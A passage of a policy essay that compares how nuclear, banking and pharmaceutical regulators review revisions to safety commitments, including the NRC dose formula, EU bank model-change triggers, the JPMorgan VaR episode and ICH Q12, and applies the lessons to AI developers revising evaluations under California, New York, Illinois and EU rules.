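The NRC set no number for how much more frequent an accident could become. An increase counts only if engineers can discern it and attribute it to the change, and they may use qualitative judgement. For radiation doses, where calculations are more reliable, the agency gave a formula:

largest increase allowed = 0.1 × (regulatory limit − current dose)

The new dose must also stay within the NRC's review guideline for that accident, which is often much lower than the limit. The table shows the agency's examples, in rem. The control-room figures are whole-body doses, and the others are thyroid doses.

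| Accident | Dose before | Dose after | Limit | Increase allowed by the formula | Guideline | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped fuel | 50 | 70 | 300 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Burst steam generator tube | 25 | 29 | 300 | 27.5 | 30 | No |
| Dropped fuel | 25 | 65 | 300 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, dose in control room | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.1 | None given | Yes |

Under the formula, operators have less freedom to make changes without permission as they approach the limit. An operator and an inspector who accept the same calculation should also agree on whether the operator needs permission. But an advisory committee told the NRC that the agency had not sufficiently justified the 10 percent figure, and also raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes.

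Small changes can add up. Suppose a plant starts at 25 rem, under a limit of 300 and with no lower guideline. If each change used a tenth of the remaining margin, the first would take the dose to 52.5 rem and the seventh to about 168. The operator would then have used more than half of the original margin without applying for permission. Operators therefore have a reason to split a large change into small ones, whereas AI developers have a reason to save their changes up. In either case, a reviewer should compare the latest version with the original as well as with the one before it.

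The formula can also penalize improvement. Suppose a plant at 70 rem installs better filters and brings the dose down to 25. A later change that raises the dose to 65 would need approval, although the plant would still be safer than it was at the start. Some commenters on the proposed rule raised this problem. An AI developer may face a similar problem if it voluntarily runs more tests than its framework requires and readers then treat the extra tests as a promise.

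In July 2026 the NRC proposed another large revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change makes an accident or malfunction no more than minimally more likely. The agency declined to allow this in 1999 without more fundamental changes to the rule. Operators could also change more of their calculation methods without approval if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models. Some applicants could choose a shorter set of quality-assurance criteria.

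The NRC was carrying out a presidential order to overhaul its regulations, and it acknowledged that some of the changes had not been priorities before the order. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in the package, on subjects ranging from the definition of construction to emergency planning. The public had 45 days to comment. Some of the measures may be overdue fixes, but a change that weakens the rules could go unnoticed among them, as in OpenAI's 2025 revision.

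### Digital controls

Replacing analogue controls with digital ones is a harder test of the ossification argument, because the new equipment can be better in most respects but worse in a crucial one. Plants have duplicate protection channels, so that if one fails to shut down the reactor, another will. This works well when the channels fail independently, but if both run the same software, a single fault can disable them together.

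Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two analogue channels fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both channels fail once in a million attempts. Each digital channel has a hardware failure once in 10,000 attempts, but a shared software fault disables both once in 100,000. A digital channel is then about nine times as reliable as an analogue one, but the digital pair is about ten times as likely to fail together. An operator that looked only at individual channels would think that switching to digital had made the plant safer.

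The 1999 rule does not discuss software, but it gives reason to expect uncertainty about whether digital upgrades need approval. The NRC said that replacing one type of component with another would usually not need approval, but that a change would need it if it invalidated a specific commitment to redundancy or diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment so that one fault cannot disable them all. A digital upgrade could fit either description. Whether it needs approval depends on how likely a shared fault is, and engineers have much less evidence about that than about how often a valve sticks.

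The NRC lets an operator install some modifications before approving their use, but at the operator's own risk. If the agency then rejects a modification, the operator has to revise it or go without the expected benefits. Because this uncertainty can be expensive, a company might keep an ageing analogue system even though its engineers would prefer a digital one.

A slow changeover could still have causes other than the rule. Operators have to pay for the equipment, find time to install it and retrain staff, and the danger of shared faults is a good reason for caution. NEI's evidence that operators hesitated concerned quality programmes, not control systems. A fairer test would compare upgrades that need approval with similar upgrades that do not, such as controls for equipment with no safety role. If operators made the upgrades that do not need approval much faster, and cost and difficulty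 did not explain the difference, licensing would be a likely cause.

The risk estimates in the 2026 proposal might help with some of these upgrades. They would help least where they depend on the chance of a shared software fault, because the operator could get the answer it wanted by assuming a low probability.

### When one commitment replaces another

Removing a commitment is easy to recognize as a reduction. But most useful revisions replace one commitment with another, and whether that is a reduction depends on what the reviewer compares.

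A reviewer who compares the old and new texts can work quickly and will catch most removals, but will also block many improvements. Comparing the effects on safety can let those improvements through, but only when somebody can measure the effects. AI evaluations are more like quality assurance than valves, because nobody can calculate how much a new biology test changes the chance of an attack. Bank supervisors use numerical tests to identify weakening, but those tests only work when there is a number to compare.

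The NRC staff's unused proposal would have compared each revised programme with a minimum standard. This would have freed operators to replace almost anything, but it would also have let a plant with a programme well above the minimum weaken it to that level without asking permission. Under a similar rule, an AI developer whose framework promised more than the law required could cut it back to the legal minimum in the same way.

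The managers who want fewer audits could reduce the uncertainty with a bridge study, running the annual audit and the weekly software checks together for a year. Suppose the audit finds 20 faults, and the software finds 19 of those and 30 others. The software does much better by that count, but the fault it missed might be a falsified record that an auditor discovered by talking to the staff. The maintenance department might also control the software, whereas independent auditors carried out the annual audit. If the plant switched to the software, it would then find more mistakes but be less protected against dishonesty.

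The sixth category on the NRC's list suggests a way to handle this, because it protects the purpose of an arrangement rather than the arrangement itself. Operators may reorganize as they like if quality staff keep their authority and independence. An AI developer could likewise record the purposes of each evaluation when adopting it, such as ruling out that a model helps novices or finding dangers that nobody has predicted. A reviewer could later check whether a replacement serves all of those purposes, and the developer could not choose them after seeing the results.

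## Bank risk models and the approval of changes

Bank supervisors can quantify one effect of a revision, the change in how much capital a bank must have. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Most banks calculate the requirement with standard risk weights. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50 percent counts as €50 million of risk-weighted assets, and under the basic 8 percent rule the bank needs €4 million of capital for it.

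Large banks may instead use their own models to set the weights, if supervisors approve. The models estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. Lower estimates reduce the capital the bank needs, so it benefits from an optimistic model, much as an AI developer benefits when its own tests find few dangers.

### Three classes of change

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) divides changes to these models into three classes:

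- material changes, which need the supervisor's permission
- lesser changes, which the bank must report at least two months before making them
- all other changes, which the bank reports afterwards, at least once a year

The regulation classifies many changes by type, whatever their effect on capital, but it also sets numerical thresholds. For credit risk, a bank needs permission for a change that cuts the whole group's risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5 percent, or cuts those the model covers by at least 15 percent. It must give advance notice of a change that cuts the risk-weighted assets the model covers by at least 5 percent. If the bank is unsure which class applies, it must choose the stricter one.

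Suppose a banking group has €300 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk. Its mortgage model covers €20 billion of them and its corporate model €60 billion. The table shows how the numerical triggers alone would classify some changes.

| Model | Before (€bn) | After (€bn) | Change for the model | Change for the group | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 20 | 19.2 | −4% | −0.27% | Report afterwards |
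| Mortgages | 20 | 17.1 | −14.5% | −0.97% | Two months' notice |
| Mortgages | 20 | 16.9 | −15.5% | −1.03% | Permission |
| Corporate loans | 60 | 55.2 | −8% | −1.6% | Permission |
| Mortgages | 20 | 26 | +30% | +2% | Report afterwards |

The second and third changes differ by only €200 million of risk-weighted assets, or €16 million of capital. A bank might well give up that much to avoid applying for permission.

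These triggers respond only to falls, so a bank can correct an optimistic model without waiting for approval, unless the type of change requires it. However, in a 2015 amendment, the European Commission set triggers for models of market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, that count rises as well as falls. A large unexpected rise can also indicate a faulty model. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted a further rule on market-risk models in July 2025, which again separates changes that need approval from those that need only notification.

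### The wait for approval

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, has admitted that requiring approval for model changes delays improvements. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) says that the number of material changes has strained supervisors and caused "undue delays". Banks told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also described the time needed for approval as "currently lengthy" in its *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025). While banks wait, they have to maintain both the old and new versions of a model.

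Some of the delayed changes were repairs that supervisors had asked for. Banks wanted the EBA to exempt such repairs from approval, but it refused, saying that the rules apply whatever the reason for a change. There is a case for checking repairs, since a bank can make them badly. But until the repair is approved, the bank continues to calculate its capital with a model that its supervisor has already criticized.

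The bank case is better evidence of ossification than the nuclear industry's complaint, because the regulators acknowledge the problem and the banks had already developed the replacements. But the EBA also blames banks that were not ready to use their new models, and it gives no average waiting time. The years it reviewed overlapped with a programme to repair banks' models, which probably made the queue longer than usual. Also, unlike the banks, the AI developer in the first section might never propose a change.

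Approvals also take up time that supervisors could spend looking for dangerous models. Banks' requests for approval triggered more than 90 percent of the 74 on-site investigations of internal models that the ECB carried out in 2025 (ECB, 2026). An AI auditor who had to approve every revision might similarly have little time to investigate tests that nobody had proposed to change.

### Faster approval, with a limit on the benefit

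The EBA's 2026 revision keeps the 1.5, 15 and 5 percent triggers but shortens the list of changes that always need permission. The European Commission must endorse the revision before it applies. A bank would still need permission to replace a simple linear model with a neural network, for example, but would normally only have to give two months' notice to clean up its data and recalibrate a model.

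The EBA decided against relying on the numerical triggers alone, because about 70 percent of the changes that had needed permission over three years would then not have needed it. It pointed out that some fundamental changes affect capital only at a different stage of the business cycle. It also rejected lower triggers, which it expected to produce mostly false alarms.

The revision also covers the tests that banks use to check their own models. Banks had argued that they might delay tightening these tests if they had to give advance notice. They also explained that a better test typically produces stricter verdicts in some cases and more lenient ones in others. The EBA now proposes to require advance notice only when a bank removes a test or lowers a pass mark in a way that "unequivocally" makes the verdict more lenient. Banks could report most other changes to tests afterwards.

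A replacement with mixed effects could therefore go ahead at once, whereas it might need permission under the nuclear "reduction in commitment" test. The bank rule would suit AI evaluations, since a new biology test may be harder than the old one in one respect and easier in another. But a bank could exploit the rule by choosing a new test that is stricter about minor faults and more lenient about serious ones.

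The ECB announced a bigger change to its own procedure. From 1 October 2026, a bank could start using a materially changed credit model shortly after submitting a complete application, if its internal control staff credibly confirmed that the model met the rules. Until the ECB had inspected the model on site, the new risk weights could not fall below 98 percent of the current ones. In sensitive cases, the ECB could still make the bank wait before using the model.

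In the example above, the bank could immediately start using the mortgage model that reduces its risk-weighted assets from €20 billion to €16.9 billion, but it would have to count at least €19.6 billion. Its capital requirement would fall by €32 million at first, instead of €248 million, and the bank would receive most of the financial benefit only after an inspection.

An AI developer could do the same when it replaces an evaluation. It would start using the new test at once, but if the results justified weaker safeguards, it would keep the existing safeguards until an outside reviewer had examined the test.

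### JPMorgan's new model

The ECB's faster procedure depends on a bank's own reviewers, and JPMorgan Chase's reviewers failed in January 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in its March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

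JPMorgan limited such trading partly by capping value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. The bank calculated VaR so that losses should exceed the estimate on only about one day in twenty. In January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days, and senior executives temporarily raised the limit.

Staff in the office had been developing a new VaR model since 2011, partly because they thought the old one overstated the risk. With the limit breached, they pressed the bank's Model Review Group to approve it quickly. The group approved it at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders having to reduce their positions, and they then increased them.

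The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. The reviewers knew this and expected the office to automate the process, but it never did. JPMorgan later found errors in the formulas. One calculation divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and so lowered the VaR.

On 10 May, the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one. It also corrected the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

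The new model was only part of the cause. It removed one reason for managers to intervene while the traders were adding to their positions. But the Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, so managers might have ignored an accurate VaR as well.

JPMorgan had told its main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, about both the breach and the new model, but the regulator did not challenge the model at the time. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate whenever a new model sharply lowers a bank's measured risk. This one-sided trigger depends only on the model's results, so it could have caught the change even if nobody had noticed the spreadsheet errors. A floor like the ECB's would have kept the Chief Investment Office's VaR at about $129 million or more until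 someone inspected the model.

JPMorgan's staff gave a plausible reason for the change, since a model can overstate risk. But the timing should have made reviewers suspicious, because the office was over its limit and needed a lower risk estimate. An AI developer that replaces an evaluation just after its latest model has crossed a threshold deserves the same suspicion, even if it has good arguments for the new test.

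### Models that were optimistic from the start

A check on changes does not help if supervisors have already approved an optimistic model. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied this problem in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, using German records of individual loans to companies. German banks began introducing internal models in 2007, one loan portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans whose capital requirements depended on a model with loans that still had standard weights.

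The study found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted. For example, if a model predicted that 2 percent of borrowers would default, the true rate might be 2.5 or 3 percent. Loans that banks made under the model-based rules had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often.

The financial crisis could explain part of this, because models built on data from better years would have underestimated defaults without anyone intending it. But the crisis also affected loans under standard weights, so it is less likely to explain the whole result. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they made under the model-based rules, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than the models implied.

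The German evidence predates the ECB's review of internal models, which ran from 2016 to 2021 and involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB says the review made the models more consistent and reliable, so it can now inspect fewer changes in advance. Behn and his co-authors therefore studied how banks used models under weaker supervision, and their findings may overstate the bias today.

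### Staying below a trigger

The simplest way to avoid a numerical trigger is to split a change. If the bank in the example cuts the risk-weighted assets of its mortgage model by 8 percent and later by another 8 percent, the total cut is 15.4 percent. A single cut of that size would need permission, but each smaller cut would need only advance notice. The regulation has banned such splitting since 2014, but supervisors still have to recognize that the two cuts belong together, which is difficult if the bank describes them as separate improvements.

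The EBA's revision is more specific. It requires banks to treat similar modifications to the same model, and any modifications they make at the same time, as one change. But if a change takes more than a year to introduce, a bank may notify its supervisor of a phased plan and measure each phase against the triggers separately.

Combining changes can also keep a bank below a trigger. Suppose the bank makes one change that would cut the mortgage figure by 18 percent and, on the same day, another that raises it by 5 percent. The net fall is 13.9 percent, so the bank would not need permission under the numerical triggers. The EBA partly deals with this by making banks report the effect of each change in a bundle.

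The rules also leave a gap when a bank applies one change to several models. The EBA considered adding up the effects for the 1.5 percent trigger but decided to measure each model separately to reduce the burden on banks. If a group has €300 billion of risk-weighted assets and four of its models cover €30 billion each, a change that cuts the risk-weighted assets under each model by 10 percent lowers the group's total by only 1 percent per model. Under the quantitative thresholds, the bank would have to give only two months' notice, although the combined cut would be 4 percent and would free €960 million of capital.

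A bank can also choose when to propose a change, although it has to measure the effect on the latest data. If a new model would cut requirements by 16 percent in a recession and 14 percent in a boom, the bank can wait for the boom. The revision also requires permission for changes that significantly affect which loans count as defaulted, but it lets each bank decide what is significant, because the EBA thought that banks' models and portfolios varied too much for a common threshold.

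None of these triggers applies to a bank that leaves its model unchanged. If its borrowers become riskier in ways that the model does not detect, the bank can keep the outdated model and hold too little capital. Supervisors have to look for such models themselves, and the ECB plans to use some of the time it saves on approvals to do so, for example by inspecting models whose results differ sharply from those of other banks or that may show weaknesses as the economy changes.

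## Drug manufacturing and changes agreed in advance

A drug maker that sells a medicine in 60 countries may have to submit a change in how it makes or tests that medicine to 60 regulators, whereas the largest euro-area banks submit a change of risk model to one supervisor. Regulators approve a drug's manufacturing process and quality tests along with the drug itself, because a different process can alter the product in ways that patients cannot see. If the company later wants a newer machine, another supplier or a more accurate test, many regulators have to agree before it can sell the resulting product in their countries.

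### Waiting for the last country

The best figures come from the industry. In *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (2024), Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues asked 25 large drug companies how long regulators had taken to approve their changes, and 18 replied. Those 18 received 146,550 approvals between 2019 and 2021, or about 2,700 per company per year. A change that needs approval in 60 countries counts 60 times, so the number of separate changes was much smaller.

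Regulators approved 72 percent of the applications within six months, the longest review the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends for major changes to vaccines. But only one of 156 countries met that limit every time, and in 33 countries more than half of the approvals took longer. Vinther and colleagues say that getting a change approved everywhere usually takes three to five years.

A company can wait that long even if most regulators are quick. If each of ten countries had an independent 72 percent chance of approving a change within six months, the chance of all ten doing so would be only about 4 percent (0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.04). Real decisions are not independent, since some regulators are usually slow and some changes are easy to approve anywhere, but the company still has to wait for the slowest country. Until then, it has to make the old version for some markets and the new version for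 others.

The versions multiply when several changes are pending at once. Six unrelated changes, each approved in some countries and not in others, could produce up to 2⁶ = 64 versions. One of Vinther's co-authors recalls a year in which a company made 83 batches of a vaccine in 55 versions. To avoid this, some companies wait to use a change until enough countries have approved it, so patients in the countries that approve it fastest wait too.

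Other industry sources describe similar delays. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) estimated that, in 63 percent of the countries it studied, a company must wait at least two years to have a 90 percent chance of approval. In 15 percent of the countries, the wait is at least three years. The trade journal BioProcess International lists new technologies and better test methods among the improvements that long reviews delay.

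Vinther and colleagues speak for the heads of quality at the 18 companies, who want regulators to require prior approval for fewer changes. The paper does not name the countries, so nobody can compare its figures with the regulators' records. The companies cause some of the delay themselves because they often apply in different countries at different times. The six months also include any time they spend answering a regulator's questions. But the figures leave out applications that companies gave up on.

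As in the nuclear case, the figures do not show how many improvements companies never attempted. Companies that win 2,700 approvals a year are still changing a lot, though some changes, such as a switch to another supplier, may not improve quality. In an informal survey, major vaccine makers reported that regulators had approved more than 99 percent of their proposed changes. This could mean that most reviews are unnecessary, but companies may propose so few bad changes because they expect a review.

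### The FDA's own account

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had acknowledged part of the problem twenty years earlier. In August 2002 it began an initiative to modernize its rules on manufacturing quality. The final report, *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century* (2004), says companies had often been reluctant to change their processes because of "perceived, and sometimes real, regulatory hurdles". *PAT* (2004), guidance the FDA issued with the report, says that many manufacturing procedures "are treated as being frozen" and that the industry's hesitancy was bad for public health. The FDA had little reason to exaggerate the harm its own rules did, although promoting a reform gave it some.

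Another paper from the initiative, the FDA's *Innovation and Continuous Improvement in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2004), explains how a procedure becomes frozen. A company's application describes how it made its early batches, and those conditions become commitments to the regulator. If the company mixed a powder for ten minutes, its staff must keep mixing for ten minutes, even when a new delivery of raw material needs longer. The company may have chosen the original time based on very little data.

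The same paper attributes the industry's inefficiency mainly to "self-imposed" constraints, a phrase that could cover the habits of both companies and regulators. It also reports other explanations, including that many executives no longer considered manufacturing important to their success. The FDA's account therefore supports the claim that regulation deterred improvement, but not the claim that regulation was the main cause of the inefficiency.

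The paper also notes that many quality limits discouraged companies from testing more thoroughly. These limits allowed no failures in the sample, so a company that tested more tablets was more likely to find one outside the limits and have to investigate the whole batch.

### Deciding which changes matter

In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the industry agree on common guidelines, adopted a remedy known as Q12, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management*. Under this guideline, a company divides its application into established conditions and supporting information. Established conditions are the legally binding details that the company needs to control to assure quality, and it must report any change to them. It can change the supporting information without telling the regulator.

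The company proposes how it will report each kind of change, and the regulator decides whether to agree. The riskiest changes need the regulator's approval before the company makes them. The company notifies the regulator of moderate-risk and low-risk changes, before or after making them. It only has to record the rest in its own files, which inspectors may check.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle* (2020) gives made-up examples of how this could work. In one, a company mixes a drug with other powders before pressing tablets. The table shows how the company's freedom to change the process depends on what it knows about it.

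| What the company might change | It has studied the process little | It has studied the process widely | It also measures the mixture continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed size of drug particles | 20–50 micrometres; approval to widen | 5–200 micrometres; notification to widen | 5–200 micrometres; notification to widen |
| Mixing speed and time | Fixed values; notification | Permitted ranges; notification to go outside them | No report |
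| Test of whether the mixture is even | Laboratory test; notification | No test at this stage | Infrared analyser; approval |

In all three cases, a company can tighten the particle range with only the lowest level of notification. Like the one-sided triggers for banks, this lets the company become stricter without a long wait.

A company that measures the mixture continuously can adjust the mixer as it likes, because the analyser would detect a bad result. But it needs approval to replace the analyser, since it relies on that one test to catch mistakes. An AI developer could similarly allow quick changes to evaluations that overlap with others, and require more review before changing the only evaluation that covers a particular danger.

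### Replacing a quality test

Q12 also lets a company and its regulator agree on a change in advance, through a post-approval change management protocol. The FDA already had a similar tool in 2004, called a comparability protocol. The company files a plan describing the change, the studies it will run and the results that would count as success. Once the regulator has approved the plan and the studies have succeeded, the company can usually make the change with a shorter review or just a notification.

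The European Medicines Agency's two sample protocols both concern moving production to another factory, but ICH also mentions changing a test at several sites. A hypothetical company checks each batch of tablets by dissolving ten of them and measuring the drug in each. The batch passes if all ten are close enough to the stated dose. The company wants to switch to an infrared scanner that can measure 300 tablets without destroying them.

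If it kept the rule against any failures, the scanner would reject too many good batches. When 1 tablet in 1,000 is outside the limits, a sample of ten contains a bad tablet about 1 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 26 percent of the time. The company therefore wants to allow up to three bad tablets in 300. It would proceed as follows:

1. It files a protocol that describes both tests and the main risk, which is that the scanner might misread tablets with a different filler. It promises a bridge study on 30 batches, six of them deliberately faulty. To pass, the scanner's average reading for every batch must be within 2 percent of the laboratory's, and it must reject all six faulty batches. The company also justifies the new limit of three tablets and proposes to notify the regulator of the switch instead of applying for approval.
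2. The regulator reviews the protocol. It might ask for more faulty batches, or insist on considering the new limit separately. It then approves the agreed version.
3. The company runs the study. The largest difference is 1.6 percent, and the scanner rejects all six faulty batches.
4. The company checks that its original assessment of the risks still holds. If it has changed the filler since filing and this makes the switch riskier, it can no longer rely on the agreed notification.
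5. It sends the results to the regulator, updates its list of established conditions and starts using the scanner. It continues to monitor whether the new test works.

If one batch had differed by 2.3 percent, the company would have had to use the ordinary procedure. It could not have avoided this by raising the limit to 2.5 percent, because a revised protocol must be at least as good as the original at assessing how the change affects quality.

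A batch in which 3 percent of the tablets are bad would pass the old test about 74 percent of the time and the new one about 2 percent. Someone who compared only the wording of the tests might still call the switch a loosening, since the number of bad tablets allowed rises from none to three. The protocol lets the company explain the switch before it has a failing batch that it wants to sell.

A hostile reading is also less likely because the company set the pass mark before the study. The company may still have tested the scanner privately and chosen a mark it knew it could meet. ICH expects a protocol to include relevant data from earlier experience, which gives the regulator a chance to ask about such tests.

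Under another part of Q12, a company can replace a test without a protocol and notify the regulator afterwards if both tests work on the same physical principle and the new one performs at least as well by the same criteria. This option doesn't cover tests that use biological reagents, or changes to the kind of statistical model that an infrared scanner often needs. Companies therefore can't use the simplest route for some of the more innovative tests.

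### Uptake since 2019

In *Path Forward to Optimise Post-approval Change Management and Facilitate Continuous Supply*, three industry groups recommend starting with protocols to benefit quickly from Q12. Vinther and colleagues are much less optimistic. They say that more than twenty years of attempts to solve the problem have made no meaningful difference, and that Q12 added paperwork.

Their figures are a weak test of Q12. The share of approvals that took more than six months was 29 percent in 2019 and 27 percent in each of the next two years, but regulators had barely had time to apply the guideline. The data also exclude changes that need only notification. If Q12 had moved many changes into that group, there would have been fewer applications, but approvals would not necessarily have been faster. The number of approvals stayed between 47,000 and 51,000 a year, so there is no sign of such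 a shift by 2021.

Countries have adopted the guideline unevenly. ICH made listing established conditions optional unless a regulator requires it. During the consultation, one comment published by the European Medicines Agency warned that established conditions were incompatible with the existing legal framework, while another said that much of the draft resembled what Japan already required. *Postapproval Changes for Drugs*, a later guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes adoption as still incomplete. It says that delays in approving changes particularly affect low- and middle-income countries, and that companies have to pay to keep large stocks of older versions.

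All 21 countries in an industry survey reported by RAPS graded post-approval changes by risk and had timelines for approving them, but they differed in how closely their categories, deadlines and required documents matched WHO guidelines. According to *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance*, more countries have introduced their own rules in recent years, which can add to the differences that Q12 was meant to reduce.

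Protocols do little to reduce repeated reviews, because each regulator has to approve the protocol for its own country. If 50 of 60 regulators accept the protocol for the scanner, the company still has to use the ordinary procedure in the other ten countries, and may have to run both tests for years. The WHO encourages regulators to rely on each other's assessments. This would address the repetition more directly, but a mistake by the first regulator could then spread to the others.

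### Changes nobody foresaw

A protocol covers only anticipated changes. Suppose the company discovers during its study that it would catch more faults by scanning the powder before pressing the tablets. It may make minor adjustments to the plan if it can justify them, but a significant change outside the protocol needs a separate application. ICH also excludes changes that the company could assess only with new safety or efficacy studies, so protocols do not help with some of the most uncertain changes.

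A company can write a protocol that it uses repeatedly for the same type of change, such as replacing one scanner with a similar one, or for several products. The protocol does not help with a method that nobody has invented yet, because the company would not know which studies to promise or what pass marks to set. An AI developer would have the same difficulty. It could agree in advance on how to replace a saturated set of biology questions with a harder set, but it could not easily agree on how to test for a danger that no existing evaluation covers.

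## How AI laws and audit proposals treat revisions

AI laws give developers no procedure for agreeing on a change with a regulator before making it, as drug makers can. Laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer revise its safety framework first and explain the change afterwards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets a developer revise first, but it expects the developer's methods to keep up with the best available, so a developer that keeps an outdated test may also have to explain why.

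### A biology test with no comparable score

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 80 percent on a specific set of 300 biology questions. Its last two models scored 94 and 95 percent, and the one it is about to release scored 96. All three need the safeguards, but the scores no longer show whether each model is more dangerous than the last.

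The developer wants to replace the questions with ten long problems. In each, a virologist tries to plan a difficult experiment with the model's help, then grades that help as none, minor or serious. The new threshold is serious help on two problems, and the new model gives serious help on only one.

The new test is better because it can still distinguish between models, but it would also let the developer release the new model without the stronger safeguards. Nobody can convert a score of 96 percent into a virologist's grade. A bridge study on these three models would reveal little because their old scores barely differ. The developer would have to include older and weaker models. A critic could fairly say the change loosens the requirements, even if the old threshold had been too cautious.

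### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies its framework rules to companies that train very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

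The law sets no standard for a developer's justification for a revision, and nobody has to decide whether the revision was a good idea, although the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first decision about whether it owes the public an explanation.

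Replacing a named test and its threshold is probably a material change. Even so, the developer in the example could adopt the new test, release its model without the stronger safeguards a week later, and publish the justification two weeks after that. Readers would get one earlier clue, because the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. A safety employee who thought the swap concealed a serious danger could also report it to the Attorney General, and the law prohibits retaliation.

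Under this law, the order of events matters more than the quality of the test. If a company stops using the old questions in March but doesn't amend its framework until June, it has broken its own rules for three months. Anthropic acknowledged a similar shortfall after replacing its placeholder autonomy tasks. A developer can avoid this by running both tests until the amended framework is ready, which takes little work when the old test is a set of questions.

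New York's law is nearly the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state amended its law to align more closely with California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same annual review and 30-day rule. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase California's law omits.

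New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, such as requiring developers to submit their frameworks. The office might use this power to require old and new test results side by side, which would help readers judge the biology swap. However, the Act does not explicitly authorize the office to reject a revision.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says the law's annual compliance audit has no equivalent in California or New York. Large developers must start hiring independent auditors in 2028.

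The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and send it to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can seek the same penalties as in New York, but an unfavourable report does not itself bring a fine.

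In the biology case, an auditor who arrived months after the switch would check that the developer published the new framework and a justification on time, and that staff followed the old text until the change and the new text afterwards. If staff had switched early, the auditor would have to explain why, and readers could learn that the deviation had produced a better test. The words "substantially" and "material" also let the auditor overlook a trivial lapse, such as an evaluation that finished three days late.

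A developer that kept the old questions would have an easier audit, because it could show the auditor a score, a threshold and the required safeguards without having to explain a revision. The auditor might approve these without mentioning that the test no longer provided useful information.

### Adherence or adequacy

Whether the auditor should mention it depends on whether the Illinois audit covers how adequate a framework is or only whether the developer follows it. The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires a developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but sets no standard for how good the approach must be. The auditor's recommendations are about how to ensure compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise describes the audit as one of compliance with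 the Act's framework requirements.

Several provisions could support a broader reading:

- The developer must update its framework "as appropriate", so an auditor could ask whether leaving a saturated test in place was appropriate.
- The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that cited a saturated test as proof of safety might break that rule, unless it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable.
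- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in AI safety, which they would hardly need just to check dates and signatures.
- Another section lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime if it includes audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that legislators thought their own audit covered the assessment as well as the paperwork.

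The narrow reading still seems more likely to prevail. The Act penalizes a developer for breaking its framework but not for having a poor one, and a developer that disliked an auditor's view of its biology test could argue that the auditor had exceeded the assignment. A cautious auditor would probably raise doubts about a test's quality only in the discussion of internal controls, if at all. The audit should therefore catch a developer that secretly drops a promised test, but it offers much less protection against a developer that openly switches to a weaker test.

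### The European code

The EU code makes it harder for developers to defend keeping an old test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the commitments, developers that sign the code commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, reassessing it regularly, and recording changes. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that signatories will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

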